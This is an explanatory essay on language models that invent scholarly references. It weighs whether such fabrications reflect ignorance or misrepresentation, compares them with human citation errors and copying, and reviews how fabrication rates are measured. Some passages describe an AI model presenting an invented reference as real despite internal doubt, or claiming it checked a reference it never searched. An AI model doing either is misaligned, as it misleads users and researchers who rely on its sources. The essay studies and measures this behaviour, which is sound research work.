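# Fabricated citations as a test of whether AI models are dishonest or ignorant

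## What a fabricated citation can and cannot show

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text piece by piece from patterns in a large body of earlier writing. When asked for sources, they sometimes supply references to works that do not exist. Naddaf and Quill (2026) examined one such reference in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, published in *Nature*. A model had produced it during a 2025 study. It attributes a 2022 article, "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", in volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, to Schleider, Abel and Weisz. No such article exists, but the details are plausible. The first author does publish on single-session interventions for teenagers and has written papers with the other two. The volume number fits the year, and the page range is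 plausible for that volume. The DOI, the identifier that publishers assign to an article, begins like the journal's real ones but leads nowhere.

A model that fabricates a citation may have had no relevant information and produced a likely reference out of ignorance. Or it may have had some information that the reference was doubtful and presented it as fact anyway, which is misrepresentation. A reader can't tell which occurred from the citation alone.

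### How a model recalls a reference

Recall from memory means producing a reference from the model's weights (the numerical parameters set by training), without any search. The weights contain no bibliography to consult. Fisher (2024), a philosopher of language, outlines the process. The model computes which words are likely to follow the words so far, picks among them with some randomness, and repeats. After a psychologist's name, the likely next words tend to include the names of real co-authors, and after a journal's name and a year, they tend to include a volume number of about the right size. The finished reference can match no existing record even when each step is sensible.

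For a famous paper, the same process usually returns the true record, because that record appears so often in the training text. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) tried to find how well known a paper must be for this to happen. Niimi asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of twenty computer-science topics and checked all 100 records by hand. Niimi used a paper's citation count as a proxy for how often its record appears in training text. The similarity between the generated and true records rose with the logarithm of the citation count (r = 0.75). A logistic curve fitted to the same data (intercept −2.360, slope 0.523) has its midpoint at 2.360/0.523 ≈ 4.51 on the natural-log scale, or about 90 citations. Recall became nearly verbatim at roughly 1,250 citations.

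Those thresholds come from one model, one discipline and 81 usable records, so they should not be generalized far. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) found the same general pattern in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. They had the older GPT-4o write literature reviews, and it invented 6% of its references on major depressive disorder and 29% of those on body dysmorphic disorder, which is much less studied.

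Models also recall some parts of a record more reliably than others. In Niimi's data, titles and first authors came back correctly at fairly low citation counts, while co-authors and journal names needed around 1,000 citations. The year showed almost no relation to citation count; Niimi suspects that the model supplies a year typical of the topic. Heavy citation does not always prevent errors, since the model can merge similar records. GPT-4.1 credited Ian Goodfellow's group with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", apparently a blend of two real Goodfellow papers with nearly identical titles and some phrasing from survey articles. It also offered a marketing paper called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", whose author names, opening words and journal seem to come from different genuine works. Naddaf and Quill report that Joe Shockman,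 whose company Grounded AI screens references for publishers, calls such composites "Frankenstein" citations.

A citation's formatting looks the same to the reader whether the model reproduced a record or assembled one. Retrieval changes the situation by putting search results or database records in the model's input as text it can cite from.

### Three kinds of fault

A reference implicitly asserts that a source exists and that it supports what the writer says, according to a 2026 audit in *The Lancet*, in a passage reproduced in the beSpacific research blog post *Fabricated citations*. Either claim can be false, and a source can exist even if the reference gets its details wrong.

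A fabricated reference, such as the Schleider article, cites a work that does not exist, as far as a stated search can show. A metadata error is a wrong detail in a reference to a real work, such as an author, year, page or identifier. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to restore a missing reference in biomedical passages. One model gave the exact title of a published study of cardiovascular adipose tissue, but with an orthodontics paper's number from PubMed, the main public index of biomedical literature.

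A quotation error occurs when a writer cites a real work for a claim that the work does not support. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay mentions a long-lived human example, in which authors assert that most academic papers are never cited and misrepresent other papers to support this. An index search cannot catch such an error, because the work exists and its details may be correct, so someone has to read the work. Topaz and colleagues checked only whether works existed and whether their details were correct.

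Whether a reference counts as fabricated or as a real paper with metadata errors depends on how closely it must match a real publication. Linardon and colleagues accepted a reference as real if they could find a publication that closely matched both title and authors. Topaz and colleagues compared only titles, and a person reviewed any candidate match with a computed text similarity of 0.90 or more. Such rules can classify the same reference differently. Niimi scored the blended Goodfellow reference as a real paper with errors, but its title falls far short of 0.90 against the paper Niimi matched it to, so on that comparison the Topaz rule would classify it as a fabrication.

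Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, found a similarly ambiguous citation in a dental journal. It credited him with a work he did not recognise. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. The journal later corrected the reference to point to the preprint, treating the original as a damaged record of a real work. Taxonomies also differ in how they classify such cases. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes how Ansari checked 100 "fabricated" citations by hand in papers from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Only 66 were total fabrications, and another 27 had partly corrupted details, some of which a different checker might classify as metadata errors.

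Anyone reporting a fabrication rate therefore needs to state both the matching rule and the denominator. The rate is the number of fabricated references divided by either all responses or only those that gave a reference. The two versions differ whenever a model sometimes declines by saying that it can't give a reliable reference.

### Accuracy and honesty

A statement is accurate if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. A scholar who cites a paper that was never written, because of a sincere but false memory, is inaccurate but honest. A scholar who makes up a title to fill a footnote is dishonest, even if the citation turns out to be accurate because a paper with that title happens to exist.

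*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, distinguishes inaccuracy from lying. Let B be the model's belief, S its statement and T the truth. The model is inaccurate when B ≠ T. It lies when S ≠ B and it intends the receiver to believe S. "Belief" here means only the answer the model gives consistently when neutral questions put it under no pressure. If its answers are inconsistent, Ren and colleagues record that it has no belief.

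That last category matters for references because a title assembled on the spot may correspond to no belief at all. The statement then contradicts no belief, so the definition of lying does not apply. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, use a broader standard they call epistemic honesty, under which a speaker should assert what it has warrant for, qualify what is uncertain and withhold the rest. A guess stated without qualification fails that standard even when the speaker has no contrary belief.

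Ignorance here means that the model has no usable information on whether a reference is real. Misrepresentation means that it presents the reference as real despite having information that it is invented or unverified. Suppose a model is about to give a reference that is in fact invented. There are four possible cases, depending on what information the model has and what answer it gives.

| Does the model have information that the reference is invented? | What it answers | Reading | What a check against public indexes records |
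|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Presents the reference as real | Misrepresentation | Fabricated reference |
| Yes | Declines | Honest withholding | No reference |
| No | Presents the reference as real | Ignorance, with a guess stated as fact | Fabricated reference |
| No | Declines | Acknowledged ignorance, or a general habit of declining | No reference |

A reference with a warning attached ("this may not be exact") lies somewhere between presenting a citation and declining to give one. Şenol and colleagues label hedged answers separately from abstentions. A model may also have no information about a title but still have information that it has run no search. If it then tells the user that it verified the reference, that is misrepresentation, regardless of what information it lacks about the title.

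A request can make it unclear whether a model is presenting a citation as real. Niimi's prompt required records in a fixed data format with no explanation. The model could leave fields blank but could not add a sentence expressing doubt. An invented record produced under these instructions is weaker evidence of false confidence than the same record volunteered in conversation.

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separate wrong answers a model gives when its parameters lack the correct one from wrong answers it gives despite having the required knowledge. They found the second kind common across models and datasets. But a model that has the required knowledge may still lack information that its answer is wrong. It could have a suitable real paper in its weights and still generate an invented one, without anything marking the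 invented one as false.

### Indifference to truth

Explaining a fabricated citation as ignorance or misrepresentation assumes that truth plays some part in how the model answers. On a third reading, which comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, it plays none. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt says that a lie misrepresents the facts and the speaker's beliefs about them, whereas bullshit misrepresents what the speaker is up to. Bullshit need not be false. Fisher gives the example of a visiting politician who declares that the people make the town what it is, without knowing or caring whether they do.

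Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to chatbots in their 2024 article *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. They call it "hard" if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, and "soft" otherwise. On their account, ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because a system without attitudes has no attitude towards truth. It would then be a mistake to ask whether the Schleider article shows ignorance or misrepresentation, because the process that generated it was meant to produce a plausible string and did so.

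Fisher thinks the comparison is broadly right but the definition is too hasty. If language models have no intentions, it is doubtful that they say anything, any more than the wind in the trees says "shhh", and a system that says nothing cannot be indifferent to the truth of what it says. Fisher therefore proposes that a model bullshits when it answers a fact-seeking prompt with some content that it has not first assessed for truth or falsity. A mindless system can meet or fail this condition, so Fisher holds that models can bullshit but need not. In October 2023, ChatGPT gave Fisher a detailed account of the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. In November, it answered the same prompt by saying that no such incident was on record. Fisher's impression was that some check had been added in between. Two conversations are weak evidence of an added check, but they do show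 that the behaviour can change.

Fisher's version is more useful for measurement. On the soft-bullshit reading, a system without attitudes produces bullshit whether its references are correct or invented, so counting either kind can't test that reading. Fisher's condition raises the factual question of whether anything in the model assesses a reference before the answer comes out, and what happens to the result. If nothing does, the model can fairly be called indifferent. If the assessment is negative and the model still gives the reference confidently, that looks like misrepresentation.

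In an intermediate case, the model may hold information that could be used to tell that the reference is invented, but not use it when generating the answer. It is unclear whether the model "has" that information in the sense the table requires.

### Why references make a good test object

For most false statements, it is hard to tell whether a model invented them or repeated them from its training text. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, give the example of the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. The claim is false, but training text may well present it as fact, so a model that repeats it may not have invented anything. For references, whether the work exists and whether the model could have seen it in training are nearly the same question. A web search for the exact title is a reasonable guide to both,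 because titles are specific enough that they rarely occur by accident, and publishers want readers to find them.

Agrawal and colleagues compared the results of that search with four computer scientists' judgements of 100 references from GPT-4. One agreed with the search on every reference and the other three on 99%. Agrawal and colleagues proposed invented references as a "model organism" for research on hallucination, the field's usual word for confident false output. Because citations can be verified, researchers can also study them at scale. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, where they call citations a "uniquely verifiable object".

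Checking whether a cited work exists usually gives a clear answer, but not always. Google Scholar creates stub entries for works that it knows only from other papers' reference lists, so a work that nobody wrote can acquire a record. Tay examined one such entry with 43 citations, some from papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If those dates are right, human carelessness is the likelier origin, and a model that now repeats the reference could be copying it from the web. Checks can also cast suspicion on genuine references. When *Nature*'s reporters checked the 100 most suspicious publications in a sample of more than 4,000, the references in 22 were genuine and 13 publications remained unresolved, some because they cited regional journals in languages other than English. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* puts the precision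 of the *Lancet* audit's automated check at 91%, so about one flag in eleven was wrong.

Better searching can reduce these errors, but a count of fabricated references would still measure only whether the references are false, not what the model believed about them. Two models might each invent 20 references in 100 answers, where one has no internal signal distinguishing those 20 from the rest and the other has a clear signal but overrides it. Their fabrication counts would be identical. A drop in the count is just as ambiguous, because a model that has stored more bibliographic records will invent fewer references without being any more honest. Şenol and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their benchmark, which uses rules to classify questions as unknown to a model rather than observing the model's knowledge directly.

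To tell dishonesty from ignorance, a tester needs a second observation of the same reference. The simplest way to get one is to ask the model about the reference again. A tester can also read the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning some models write before answering, or use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Probes are often scored by AUC, the chance that the probe rates a random invented reference as more suspect than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even an AUC near 1 would not show whether the model, when it wrote the reference, used the information the probe detects.

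## How often people get citations wrong, and how the errors spread

Human authors also get references wrong, and researchers have counted their mistakes since the 1980s. Most of the counts come from medicine and concern quotation errors, in which a real source does not support the claim that cites it. In this literature, a "quotation" is any statement an author attributes to a source, whether or not it repeats the source's words.

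### Quotation errors

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies in which researchers looked up cited sources and judged whether they supported the claims. The studies covered 32,074 quotations, and the pooled estimate is that 16.9% of quotations were wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1–20.0%).

About half of these were major errors (8.0% of quotations), in which the source does not support the claim at all. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, gives the example of an author who cited an article by Lowe as evidence that alcohol raises the risk of oesophageal cancer, when the article was about treatment and did not discuss causes. Minor errors, such as writing "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients, made up 7.8%. Another 5.3% were secondary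 quotations, where an author cites a review for a finding that the review took from another source. The three figures add up to more than the overall 16.9% because each comes from a different subset of the studies, and some studies count secondary quotations as minor errors.

The confidence interval describes the average across studies. A new study's result could differ widely from that average, and its 95% prediction interval runs from 5% to 46%. Baethge and Jergas pooled the rates as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which turns the average of 16.9% into −1.59. The variance between studies on that scale was 0.493, so the standard deviation was about 0.70. Two standard deviations either side of −1.59 are −3.0 and −0.2, or roughly 5% and 45%. Uncertainty in the average itself accounts for the remaining percentage point.

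It is unclear why the studies differ so much. Total error rates were similar in surgical and non-surgical fields, and journals with higher impact factors had only slightly lower rates (a correlation of −0.25). Some of the spread may come from the raters, since Reddy and colleagues found in 2008 that raters often disagreed about minor errors. So a tester who finds that a model misquotes 30% of its sources can't conclude that it does worse than people unless the same raters have also judged human writing from the same field.

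Baethge and Jergas found no improvement in the error rate over the period the studies cover, 1984 to 2022. The fitted slope was nearly flat, at −0.002 in log-odds per year, but its confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.02. A steady slope of −0.03 would have cut the odds of an error by about two thirds over those 38 years, so the data don't rule out a substantial improvement.

### Why the estimate fell from 25.4%

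Ten years earlier, in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, the same two researchers had estimated from 28 studies that 25.4% of references were wrong or problematic (Jergas and Baethge, 2015). The two reviews used different denominators, so the much lower figure in 2025 does not mean that authors had become more careful.

Most of the original studies divided the number of wrong quotations by the number of references. But authors often cite the same reference more than once. Suppose an article cites its 100 references 156 times, and 25 of those quotations are wrong. The error rate is 25% if you divide by references but 16% if you divide by quotations. Mogull pointed out that dividing by references doesn't give a true percentage, because the errors are not a subset of the references. Mogull divided by quotations instead, leaving out secondary quotations where the data allowed,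 and calculated a rate of 14.5%.

In their 2025 review, Baethge and Jergas also divided the number of errors by the number of quotations. Twenty-two studies reported only the number of references, so for those they assumed 1.56 quotations per reference, the average in the studies that reported both. When they recalculated the 28 older studies this way, the error rate fell from 25.4% to 17.0%, almost the same as the new overall rate.

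This correction may go too far. The studies with an estimated denominator had a pooled error rate of 12.7%, against 21.5% for the others. Baethge and Jergas take the gap as a sign that their overall estimate is conservative. One possible reason, suggested in the 2015 review, is that many of the older studies recorded at most one error per reference. Raising the denominator by 56% without adjusting this capped error count makes the rate too low. If we trust only the studies that needed no estimate, the human error rate is closer to one in five.

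Studies outside medicine have found similar or higher rates. Teixeira, Thomaz and colleagues (2013), in *Incorrect Citations Give Unfair Credit to Review Authors in Ecology Journals*, judged 22% of citations inaccurate and found that another 15% credited a review for other people's ideas.

### Metadata errors

Wrong volume numbers, pages and years are easier to judge because they can be checked against a correct version. In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, Simkin and Roychowdhury examined citations to twelve famous papers, nearly all in physics, recorded in the ISI citation database. Their counts add up to 914 misprinted citations out of 17,879, or about 5%. The rate for individual papers ranged from about 2% to 15%. The paper with the highest rate had a five-digit page number, which gives a typist more chances to make a mistake.

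Simkin and Roychowdhury's 5% does not count wrong titles or misspelled author names. It does include some errors that came from the database rather than the citing authors. When Simkin and Roychowdhury checked 88 of the misprints against the original articles, 16 of the citations were correct in print. If that share held for all the misprints, the citing authors' own error rate would be about 4%.

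### Estimating how many references are copied

Only 248 of the 914 misprints were distinct. Two people who independently misprint a four-digit page number are unlikely to produce the same wrong number, so most of the repeats must come from copying. Simkin and Roychowdhury had already used such repeats in *Read before you cite!* (2002) to estimate how many citers consult the original. They compared the method to the "lie scale" in a psychological test, a set of questions to which only one answer is believable. They suggested that the question for scientists would be whether they read all the papers they cite.

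Their main example was a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless with about 4,300 citations. Call the number of citations N, the number of misprinted ones T and the number of distinct misprints D. Here T was 196 and D was 45, and the most common misprint appeared 78 times. So 196 − 45 = 151 citers had repeated a misprint that somebody else had already made. Simkin and Roychowdhury counted these as copiers and gave the other 45 the benefit of the doubt. If R is the share of citers who consulted the original, then

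R ≈ D/T = 45/196 ≈ 0.23.

Someone who copies a correct reference leaves no trace, so the calculation treats the people behind the misprints as a sample of all 4,300.

This first estimate is probably too generous, because some of the 45 may have made their misprint while copying. To allow for that, Simkin and Roychowdhury built a model of how a reference spreads. Each new citer comes across the paper in the reference list of an earlier article. With probability R the citer goes to the original for the details, and otherwise copies them from that list. In either case the citer introduces a new misprint with probability M. The number of misprinted citations then grows, with each new citation, at the rate

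dT/dN = M + (1 − R)(1 − M) × T/N.

The first term is the chance of a new misprint. The second is the chance that a citer copies, makes no new slip, and happens to have copied from a citation that was already misprinted. After enough citations, the misprinted share T/N settles down, and dT/dN must then equal T/N. Solving for the share gives

T/N = M/(R + M − RM).

Every new misprint is assumed to be distinct, so D = NM, and M is 45/4,300, or about 1%. Putting this into the previous equation and solving for R gives

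R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D) = (45/196) × (4,104/4,255) ≈ 0.22.

However, the share of misprints may not have stabilized. The first citations were presumably correct, so early copiers had few errors to pick up. Reaching 196 misprints would therefore have taken more copying, and correcting for this lowers R to 0.17.

For the other papers, D/T ranged from 0.12 to 0.58. Simkin and Roychowdhury then ran simulations assuming that R was the same for all twelve papers. The median estimate of R was 18%, with a 95% probability that it was below 34%, and the differences between the papers were no larger than chance would produce. They concluded that scientists copy about 70–90% of their citations from other reference lists.

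That range fits heavily cited papers better than rarely cited ones. The model's R applies only to people who find a paper through someone else's reference list, and anyone who finds it directly has no list to copy from. Direct discovery has little effect on the estimate for a paper with 4,300 citations. It has a much larger effect for a paper with ten, where, under the model, about four of the ten citers would have used the original. Averaging over the citation counts of papers in *Physical Review D* raises the estimate to about a third.

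Copying also spreads errors in wording. Robert Rosenthal's well-known 1979 paper is titled "The file drawer problem and tolerance for null results". According to Mindwise's *Citing is Easy, Reading is Hard*, a 2012 editorial about psychology's crisis of confidence cited it as "An introduction to the file drawer problem", and 21 later papers repeated the wrong title.

### Objections to the estimate

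The press reported the estimate as a finding that scientists don't read what they cite. *Sloppy Science*, a blog post from Princeton's CITP, objects that copying a reference does not prove that the copier never read the work. The post's author often reads a paper one day and looks up its bibliographic details elsewhere on another day.

Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that they can't rigorously prove that copiers haven't read the paper, but say the simplest explanation is that they haven't. They also count as a "reader" anyone who got the details from a trusted source, including a bibliographic database, even if that person never opened the paper. R therefore measures where the details in a reference came from, and the share of citers who read the work could be higher or lower.

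The data also have problems. Stegmann (2002), in *Read before you cite!*, a mailing-list message named after the paper, checked five of the articles that the database listed with the 78-fold misprint. Two contained it, but the other three had cited Kosterlitz and Thouless correctly. Databases also get titles wrong. The ProQuest record for the *Nature* news story on the study, Ball (2002), gives the title as *Paper trail reveals references to unread by citing authors*, where Stegmann has "go unread".

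Some people also repeated their own earlier mistakes. Simkin and Roychowdhury found that 39 of the repeated misprints were in papers that shared an author with an earlier paper containing the same misprint. Leaving those out reduces T to 157 and raises D/T to 0.29. Database errors accounted for 18% of the misprints in the sample of 88. If they accounted for a further 18% of the original 196, and all of them were repeats, about 121 misprints would remain and D/T would be 0.37.

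Some slips may also be so natural that people make them independently. Simkin and Roychowdhury counted more than fifty likely misprints for a typical reference, such as a dropped digit or two swapped digits. If all were equally likely, each would appear about four times among 196 misprints. For one to appear 78 times without copying, about 40% of the people who made a misprint would have to make that same one independently.

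*How Many Cited Papers are Not Read by Citing Authors?* (2003), a newsletter item from the US Office of Research Integrity, mentions a higher estimate from a physicist who had studied citation statistics. He or she thought about 50% of citing authors had read the original paper. The item gives no calculation for this figure. The corrections above also raise the estimate, but to less than 50% for the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper.

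For ordinary papers, 50% is more plausible. *Why (almost) Everything We Know About Citations is Wrong* surveyed thousands of authors about specific references they had made, and its preliminary finding is that authors know the famous papers they cite less well than the others. The misprint method only works on famous papers, because others don't gather enough misprints, so its results come from the papers that citers are least likely to know well.

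### The phantom reference

Copying can also spread a reference to a work that never existed. The author guidelines of an Elsevier journal included a reference to "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, dated 2000, in volume 163 of the *Journal of Science Communications*. Pieter Kroonenberg, an emeritus professor of statistics at Leiden, tried to find the paper, but neither it nor the journal existed. The publisher had made up the reference to show authors how to format one.

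*The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) found 398 records citing the nonexistent Van der Geer paper in Web of Science, a major citation database. Nearly 90% were conference papers, many of them in Elsevier's Procedia series. Anne-Wil Harzing, a professor of management, found the likely explanation in a conference's submission template, which used the Van der Geer paper as a sample reference. Authors were supposed to replace the sample text with their own. Some apparently kept the reference as a pattern and forgot to delete it, and no editor noticed.

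A leftover entry explains why the phantom was in the reference lists, but some articles also cited it in the text. Harzing and Kroonenberg could open 12 of the 20 most-cited articles that the database recorded as citing the phantom. Eight used it to support statements about subjects such as semiconductors, blood pressure and resistance to cancer drugs, which have nothing to do with scientific writing. Three listed it without citing it in the text, and one did not include it at all, presumably because of a database error.

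Harzing suspects a combination of numbered references and a fault in the typesetting software. If a sample entry stays at the top of the list as number 1, every "[1]" in the text points to it, including those that the author meant for another source. Harzing returned to the subject in *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019), by which time the total had passed 500. Eight of the 11 recent journal articles she could open cited the phantom for an unrelated claim. It was number 1 in six of them, but numbers 13 and 18 in the other two, which this kind of accident would not explain.

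At least one reader wasted time searching for the phantom paper after seeing it cited and thinking it looked interesting, according to a comment in MetaFilter's *The mystery of the phantom reference* (2020). The discussion thread also links to an essay on the case by Rhodri Leng, "The phantom reference and the propagation of error".

Someone checking these citations against an index would class them all as fabricated, although the people who cited the paper had not invented it and the publisher had meant it only as an example. Counts of fabricated references in published work should therefore include the number of distinct references as well as the total, because 500 citations of one nonexistent paper are evidence of copying and poor checking rather than of 500 separate inventions.

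### What the errors say about honesty

Many human citation errors are careless. Baethge and Jergas note that authors can misread a source, work under time pressure, or revise a passage and forget to update its references. An author who does any of these, or who accidentally leaves a sample entry in a template, may sincerely believe the citation is right.

Authors who copy a reference without opening the source know they haven't opened it. Whether they mislead anyone depends on what a citation means. If it only shows where to find something, copiers make no false claim about their own work, though they vouch for a source they haven't checked. If it also implies that the author consulted the source, they misrepresent what they did, even when every detail of the reference is correct.

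Researchers don't fully agree on how wrong it is to copy citations without reading the sources. Kaiser, Drivdal and colleagues (2021), in *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers*, asked about copying other people's citations "to create the impression of having consulted a source". Of the roughly 7,200 who answered, 78% called this quite or very problematic, and 22% called it somewhat problematic or not problematic at all. Some guidance is stricter. *Highlighting common pitfalls to avoid when writing the medical education manuscript* discusses copying citations unchecked under the label "falsified literature research". But a researcher in the MetaFilter thread, whose last paper had seven authors and 97 references, thought it unrealistic to expect all seven to read all 97.

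About 20% of the Norwegian respondents said they had copied citations to create this impression at least once in the previous three years. Only 0.2%, or 12 people, admitted to inventing data. The true shares could well be higher, since only about a quarter of the researchers replied and they were reporting their own behaviour. Because the question described a pretence, the answers are better evidence of misrepresentation than a repeated misprint, which can show that someone copied a reference but not what they wanted readers to believe.

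Partial reading is even more common. Mindwise reports that more than three quarters of authors surveyed for *Literature practices* (Klitzing, Hoekstra and Strijbos, 2019) admitted to citing papers they had read only in part. This isn't necessarily dishonest, since an author can check a single result without reading the whole paper.

There is much less evidence about people who deliberately invent references. Mogull quotes Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, warning that cited sources may be "misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable and occasionally even imaginary", but Ingelfinger gave no rate. Techno-Science's *Discovery of scientific fraud aimed at boosting research impact* describes a different kind of deliberate deception, in which "phantom references" artificially inflate citation counts. Despite their name, these references must point to real works,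 unlike the one in the Van der Geer case, because their purpose is to raise somebody's citation count.

The medical reviews don't show how often people make up references either. Jergas and Baethge's 2015 calculation excluded references that were too faulty for researchers to trace, which would have removed any work an author had made up.

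## Measuring how often a model invents references

Researchers who test language models count the untraceable references that Jergas and Baethge left out. When Walters and Wilder tested ChatGPT in 2023, they separated invented works from errors in references to real ones. Later tests keep that distinction but cover more models and automate the searching. In 2026, Topaz and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests, covering 26 models that eight developers released between March 2023 and May 2026.

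### Passages, prompts and settings

To test models, Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from published biomedical papers in ten domains and replaced one reference in each with a placeholder. They had previously identified 50 of the removed references as fabrications. The other 19 were real and served as controls. The models rarely reproduced the original fabrications, but a passage that cited an invented source may have no real paper that fits it, which could make a model more likely to invent another. The headline rates combine both kinds of passage, so they don't show whether this happened.

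The rate of invented references can vary widely by topic. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. The average share of invented references ranged from 29% in computational linguistics to 80% in digital libraries. A narrower request can also raise the rate. When Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a general review of binge eating disorder, it invented 6 of 36 references, compared with 11 of 24 for a specialized review.

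The prompt should specify which details the model must supply. Topaz and colleagues gave each model the full passage and asked for the title, authors, journal, year, and a DOI or PubMed number. They used two wordings of the prompt and repeated the runs. For models with an adjustable temperature (how randomly the model picks its words), they tried two settings.

It also matters whether the model can decline. Xu and colleagues demanded an exact number of references, forbade an empty list and told the models not to add apologies. A model that follows those instructions can't decline, so its fabrication rate is weak evidence of how willing it is to admit ignorance.

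Topaz and colleagues asked for one reference per response. Other testers ask for lists, which yield more data per request. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) used lists of 5, 10 and 15 references in eight citation styles. Xu and colleagues found no consistent difference in invention between lists of 10, 20 and 30 references, though longer lists might be expected to contain more inventions as a model runs out of famous papers.

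Measuring recall from memory requires switching search off. Topaz and colleagues did this by accessing the models through their programming interfaces without web search. Xu and colleagues' headline rates combine results from an offline setting and a setting with online search and step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5 invented 42.5% of its references offline and 59.0% with search and reasoning, for a headline rate of 50.9%. The offline rate is the appropriate measure of recall from memory. Xu and colleagues controlled both settings through an outside service, which may not reproduce each developer's own search system.

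A tester should also record how much reasoning the model did. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) asked GPT-5.5, without search, for 20 references related to each of 1,000 papers. They could verify 78.3% of the references at the low effort setting and 84.8% at the high one. The average gain per paper was 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.8–7.3). Part of the gain may come from a shift towards better-known papers, which are easier to find in an index.

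### Parsing, matching and classifying

Once the model has answered, software splits each reference into its title, authors and other fields. Some responses fail at this stage. Xu and colleagues asked for a structured data format and excluded from their rates the 9% of responses that did not follow it. One small ByteDance model produced the right format only 49% of the time, so its reported rate of 79% covers about half of its responses. Topaz and colleagues excluded only 359 empty or fragmentary responses, about 1.4% of the total.

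The next step is to look for the title in several indexes, since none covers everything. Topaz and colleagues searched PubMed, Google Scholar, Crossref (where publishers register DOIs) and OpenAlex (an open catalogue of scholarly works). They ignored differences in case and punctuation and calculated a similarity between the generated title and each title they found. With M matching characters and L characters in the two titles together, the similarity is

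2M/L.

Two 80-character titles reach the threshold of 0.90 if 72 characters match. A search result from an index is, by itself, weak evidence that a reference exists. Mobini and colleagues found no acceptable match for 2,480 references at low effort, even though Crossref had returned candidate records for all of them.

Somebody then has to review the near matches, because a title can score above 0.90 and still belong to a different paper. This review removes false matches, but a real paper can still be counted as invented if the model heavily reworded its title.

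Xu and colleagues also chose a threshold of 0.9, because only 0.4% of the references in published papers scored 0.9 or lower. The threshold therefore rarely rejects a properly cited work. About half of the model-generated references scored 0.9 or lower, but their scores rose gradually, without a clear break, so a small change in the threshold can reclassify many of them.

The share of references counted as invented can depend heavily on how close a match is required. A 2026 audit of ten commercially available models covered 69,557 references in structural engineering, biomedicine, climate science and AI, and scored each match from 0 to 100. When a reference needed a score of 80 to count as real, 41.7% were counted as invented. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduced that to 17.4%, with the same references and searches.

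After matching, Topaz and colleagues put each response into one of four classes:

- **Verifiable:** the title matches a real paper, and a DOI or PubMed number leads to that paper.
- **Partial match:** the title matches a real paper, but no identifier leads to it.
- **Fabricated:** the title matches no paper in the indexes.
- **Declined:** the model refuses to supply a reference.

A working DOI doesn't prove that a reference is real. GPT-4o attached DOIs to 33 of the fabricated references that Linardon and colleagues found, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles.

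### Reporting uncertainty by passage

Topaz and colleagues classified 24,518 responses, but these are not 24,518 independent observations. They all concern the same 69 passages, and some passages are harder than others. Treating the responses as independent would give the overall fabrication rate of 55.4% a margin of error of only

1.96 × √(0.554 × 0.446 / 24,518) ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6 percentage points.

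Topaz and colleagues instead used a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. They drew 69 passages at random from the original 69, allowing repeats, kept all the responses to each passage drawn, and recalculated the rate. They repeated this 10,000 times, and the spread of the results gave a 95% interval of 50.2% to 60.5%.

That interval is about eight times as wide as the one that assumes independence. The data give about as precise an estimate of the overall rate as 360 independent responses would. Adding new passages would narrow the interval, but running the same ones again would hardly change it.

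### Results for the 26 models

Across all the models, 55.4% of responses contained a fabricated reference, 30.9% a verifiable one and 12.0% a partial match. Models declined in the remaining 1.7%. The fabrication rate ranged from 10.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Mistral's small model Ministral 3B, which produced no verifiable references.

The overall rate depends heavily on which models are in the set. For every developer with models of different sizes, the smallest gave the fewest verifiable references. Only 0.9% of the references from Alibaba's Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters were verifiable, compared with 12.9% from the Qwen3 model with 235 billion.

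The five models released in 2026 fabricated a reference in 35.3% of their responses (95% interval 29.2–41.8%). About half of those fabrications came from one model, Mistral Small. The rate for the other four was 23.5%. Topaz and colleagues point out that newer models may do better partly because their training data extends to a later date.

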